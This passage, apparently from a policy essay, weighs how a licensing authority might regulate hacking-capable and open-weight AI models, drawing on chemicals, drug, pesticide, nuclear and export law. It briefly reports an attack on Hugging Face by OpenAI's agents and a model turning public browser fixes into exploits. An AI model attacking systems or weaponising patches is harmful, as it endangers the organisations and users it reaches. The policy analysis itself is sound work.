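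An authority can allow for this by treating publication of the weights as a final decision, separate from the licence to release. The developer could first run the model on its own computers for six months, letting the authority see how people tried to misuse it before deciding about the weights. This would delay the benefits of open weights. AISI notes that users of open-weight models can keep their data private, and that no provider can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

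Even a well-timed refusal protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January at four months.

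The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) examined the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
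|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

If foreign developers keep publishing their weights, a national ban on a new hacking model would therefore delay access to its capabilities by roughly half a year. The delay may be somewhat longer, because these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had it for months before that. Some open-weight developers also train on the answers of closed models, so a model that nobody can use would be harder to imitate. But the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare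 a decision. If an AI authority took as long, an equivalent open-weight model could have been available for seven to ten months by then.

### One disaster or many small harms

Each plating shop exposes a few workers to a small risk of cancer. Across hundreds of shops, the total number of cases is fairly predictable. If an authority expects 100 cases and they occur independently, the actual number will usually be within about 20 of that. An authority can therefore estimate the harm, compare it with the benefits and correct its figures later. A pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen would happen once or not at all, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate its probability.

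Besides making the comparison of costs and benefits fragile, this weakens the practice of judging each application separately. Suppose that an authority licenses 60 models a year, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every applicant could argue that its own risk was small, but over ten years:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^600 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

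The authority could set a limit on the total risk from all licensed models and divide it among them. If the public would accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the limit for each of the 60 models would be one in 600,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small in an AI model, so in practice the authority would have to license fewer of the most dangerous models or require several safeguards that do not all fail for the same reason. This would only partly solve the problem, because the authority would still be guessing at the risk of each model.

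Hacking may resemble chemical harm more than this suggests. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that a leak of Mythos in April 2026 would have caused more security incidents but left the world more or less fine. He judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. Then came a surge of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view that open-weight models speed up existing risks without changing their nature, but he says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

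If Lambert is right, insurers and police will soon have thousands of incidents to count, and an authority could estimate the harm from hacking models much as it does for carcinogens. The estimate would still miss the worst cases, such as malware like NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. An authority could reasonably weigh harms against benefits for routine hacking abilities, while applying a fixed limit to pathogens and self-spreading attacks.

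### Falling costs and the number of suppliers

Licensing is easiest when only a few companies can supply the dangerous thing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year:

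cost after t years = initial cost ÷ 13^t

If a working exploit cost $100,000 in computing when a model first wrote one, it would cost about $7,700 a year later and $590 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five to 10 times a year, which would put the cost after two years at $1,000 to $4,000. Even at that rate, an ability that at first only a government could use routinely would become affordable for a small criminal group.

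None of the five tests measured hacking, but AISI's figures suggest that hacking is getting cheaper too. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which a company may set below its costs to win customers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

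The falling price of AI capabilities mainly weakens access licences. When a model needs a large data centre, an authority can supervise the few companies that run it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Someone who runs such a model at home has no supplier to check their identity or log their use.

An authority can adjust its capability test to allow for falling prices. The draft entry for software flaws allows $1,000 of computing per program. If prices fall 13-fold over a 12-month licence, an attacker with $1,000 at the end of it could buy what costs $13,000 today, so the authority should test with $13,000. It should also plan for the control to end at the current threshold once freely downloadable models reach it. The authority could then raise the threshold so that licences cover only models that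 add to the danger, and the government could spend more on repairing software.

### When a refusal makes people less safe

Refusing a company a chemical licence usually costs money, through lost profits and jobs or a coating that wears out sooner. Refusing a hacking model to the people who protect computers can cause the kind of harm that the licence is meant to prevent, because flaws they would have found stay unfixed. This weakens the case for the rule that the applicant loses when the evidence is inconclusive. That rule errs on the side of safety for a carcinogen, but in cyber defence the authority may not know whether granting or refusing the licence is safer.

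The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the campaign group SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

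They may both be right, about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a new tool immediately, but a hospital has to wait for its software suppliers. Finding flaws faster does little for users who receive the repairs late, and the delay itself is dangerous. In a report Epoch AI published in October, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

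AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A slow licensing procedure uses up that time. Suppose that the lag is 180 days and that a bank needs 90 days to find and repair its worst flaws. If the authority takes 60 days to approve the bank's access, the bank finishes with 30 days to spare. If approval takes 120 days:

days of exposure = 120 + 90 − 180 = 30

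The authority should therefore decide on access for defenders before general release, and much faster. It could give the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids provisional access within days, for use only on software they run themselves, and examine their logs afterwards. Makers of widely used software should come first, because a single fix from them protects all their customers. An attacker could still steal an account or bribe an employee, so early access needs the same identity checks and logging as a full licence.

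### Models run from another country

If a chrome plater leaves the EU because it was refused authorisation, workers in the EU at least no longer breathe its chromium. Refusing to authorise a hacking model protects an EU hospital much less, because an attacker can run the model abroad and reach the hospital over the internet. The threat of losing access to the EU market does not deter the attacker, who has nothing to sell there.

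The EU can still use conditions on market access to regulate developers that want European customers, including foreign developers. It depends on other governments to regulate the rest, above all those of the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable closed and open-weight models.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers their September summit. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would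 work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting. A safety channel between the two governments could be valuable if someone stole a model or lost control of one. But neither has publicly promised to license its developers or to stop them from publishing dangerous weights.

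The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to be able to shut down models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The common format could let a licensing authority rely on another country's tests instead of repeating them.

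Developers' promise to shut models down covers only operations within their control, so it excludes every downloaded copy. For open-weight models, they acknowledge only the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of openness. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and 10 companies as signatories. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Neither list includes the Chinese developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. The call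 therefore does not extend the half-year that a national ban might gain.

### Chemicals with similar problems

Chemicals arguably present most of these difficulties too. PFAS will remain in soil and water long after factories stop making them, and REACH partly allows for this by barring persistent, accumulating substances from the adequate control route. But chemicals become more dilute as they spread, and the total stops growing when production stops. Each copy of an AI model is as capable as the original, and its users can make it more capable with better tools.

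Gases that destroy the ozone layer harm people far from the country that releases them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore required its members to ban imports of those gases from non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually did. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Governments could adopt similar trade rules for AI services and chips. They could also use satellites to look for large training centres, but no measurement would reveal who was running a downloaded model on a few machines.

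Dangerous chemicals, too, are sometimes needed to develop defences against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member country hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, for instance to test gas masks. A weight limit would not work for software, since a single copy can serve any number of users. But the convention also confines most production of these agents to one small, inspected facility in each country, and a government could similarly allow the most dangerous models only at a few supervised sites.

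Chemicals can also cause disasters, such as the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The EU's Seveso Directive requires operators of the most hazardous sites to write safety reports and emergency plans. Chemicals law as a whole therefore covers most of the problems that a hazardous AI model presents, but through separate treaties and directives. A government that copied only REACH authorisation would copy the part written for everyday exposure.

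### Drugs, pesticides, reactors and exports

Drug approval is better than REACH at producing evidence while limiting harm. A company first gives a new drug to a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and the regulator can stop the trials at any stage. An AI developer could widen access to a model in the same way before the authority considered the weights. Drug regulators also consider how a refusal would harm patients, and they can restrict a risky drug to people with a prescription. But a trial limits harm only if the harm falls on the participants, and a model that helped one tester start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it.

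Drug law also shows why deadlines need care. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required evidence that drugs worked.

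Pesticides also have to be dangerous to work, and their approval system is the best model for giving defenders access to hazardous AI capabilities. The EU approves the active ingredient once, each member state then authorises particular products and uses, and professional users must hold a training certificate. An AI authority could examine a model once and then apply a simpler check to each class of user. EU law also lets a state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days when farmers have no other reasonable way to contain a danger. Several states used this power year after year to allow seed treatments that the EU had banned, until the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they could not. Emergency access to AI for cyber defenders would therefore need a firm limit on renewals.

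Nuclear licensing was built around rare disasters. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, which lets them estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. American regulators use a benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage at each reactor. Worldwide, the cores of at least five power reactors have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because many reactors are older than the benchmark, but three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled equipment that was supposed to fail independently.

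An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, so an authority could not copy the risk calculation that depends on them. It could still use layers of protection, study near misses and station inspectors permanently at each site, as is done at plants.

Export control handles jurisdiction and copying better than REACH. The authority decides before the item leaves, and American rules can still apply abroad, so that a foreign buyer needs permission to pass it on. But these rules generally exempt published software. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not open-weight models, and the government abandoned it that May. Enforcement is difficult even for physical goods, and stolen weights would be much easier to move. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

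### Would an FDA for AI work?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), a leading history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on required experiments. They argue that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit the most advanced AI models badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and a risk may spread from one user to many other people. Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third sell it.

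Carpenter and Ezell leave licensing open but suggest that regulators first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods. Carpenter's history of the FDA gives a reason not to wait too long. Because the FDA could refuse a drug, companies designed their trials to satisfy it. AI developers would probably improve their safety tests faster too if a release depended on the results, though they would also have more reason to tune their models to those tests.

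*Certified Safe* proposes borrowing from aviation to deal with the difficulty of defining the product. While a model is in training, the regulator and the developer would agree requirements for that model, with an experiment to test each one. This should work better for unfamiliar models than a fixed test would. The danger is that the developer, which knows far more about the model, will in effect choose the tests it has to pass. The American aviation regulator left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's staff, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

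### The case for private oversight bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and proposes private bodies instead. The government would authorise and oversee several, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one and accept a higher standard of care. In return, courts could not hold it liable in tort (the law of compensation for harm) when customers misused its models.

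Ball would also have these private bodies examine the whole company, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a fixed threshold soon covers far more models than intended. This approach suits AI, which changes and gets cheaper quickly. Private bodies can hire specialists at market salaries, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that they can find weaknesses a developer has missed.

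The proposal's weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out. Competition might also reward the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a body's authorisation, but officials might notice the problem only after an accident. Protection from liability removes one reason to prevent misuse, although a developer that met a high standard might still be safer than one that merely feared lawsuits. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a compulsory version, in which the government sets the required outcomes and every company must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

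Neither version solves the problem of open weights. Ball acknowledges that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee several of the safeguards a private body might require, and says it is unclear how to resolve this. In 2025 he thought the benefits of the most capable open-weight models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. Private bodies could do most of the testing and routine inspection for a licensing authority, which would ease its shortage of staff. The public authority should still decide whether a dangerous model's weights may be published, because nobody can reverse publication and most of the people at risk are not customers of any developer.
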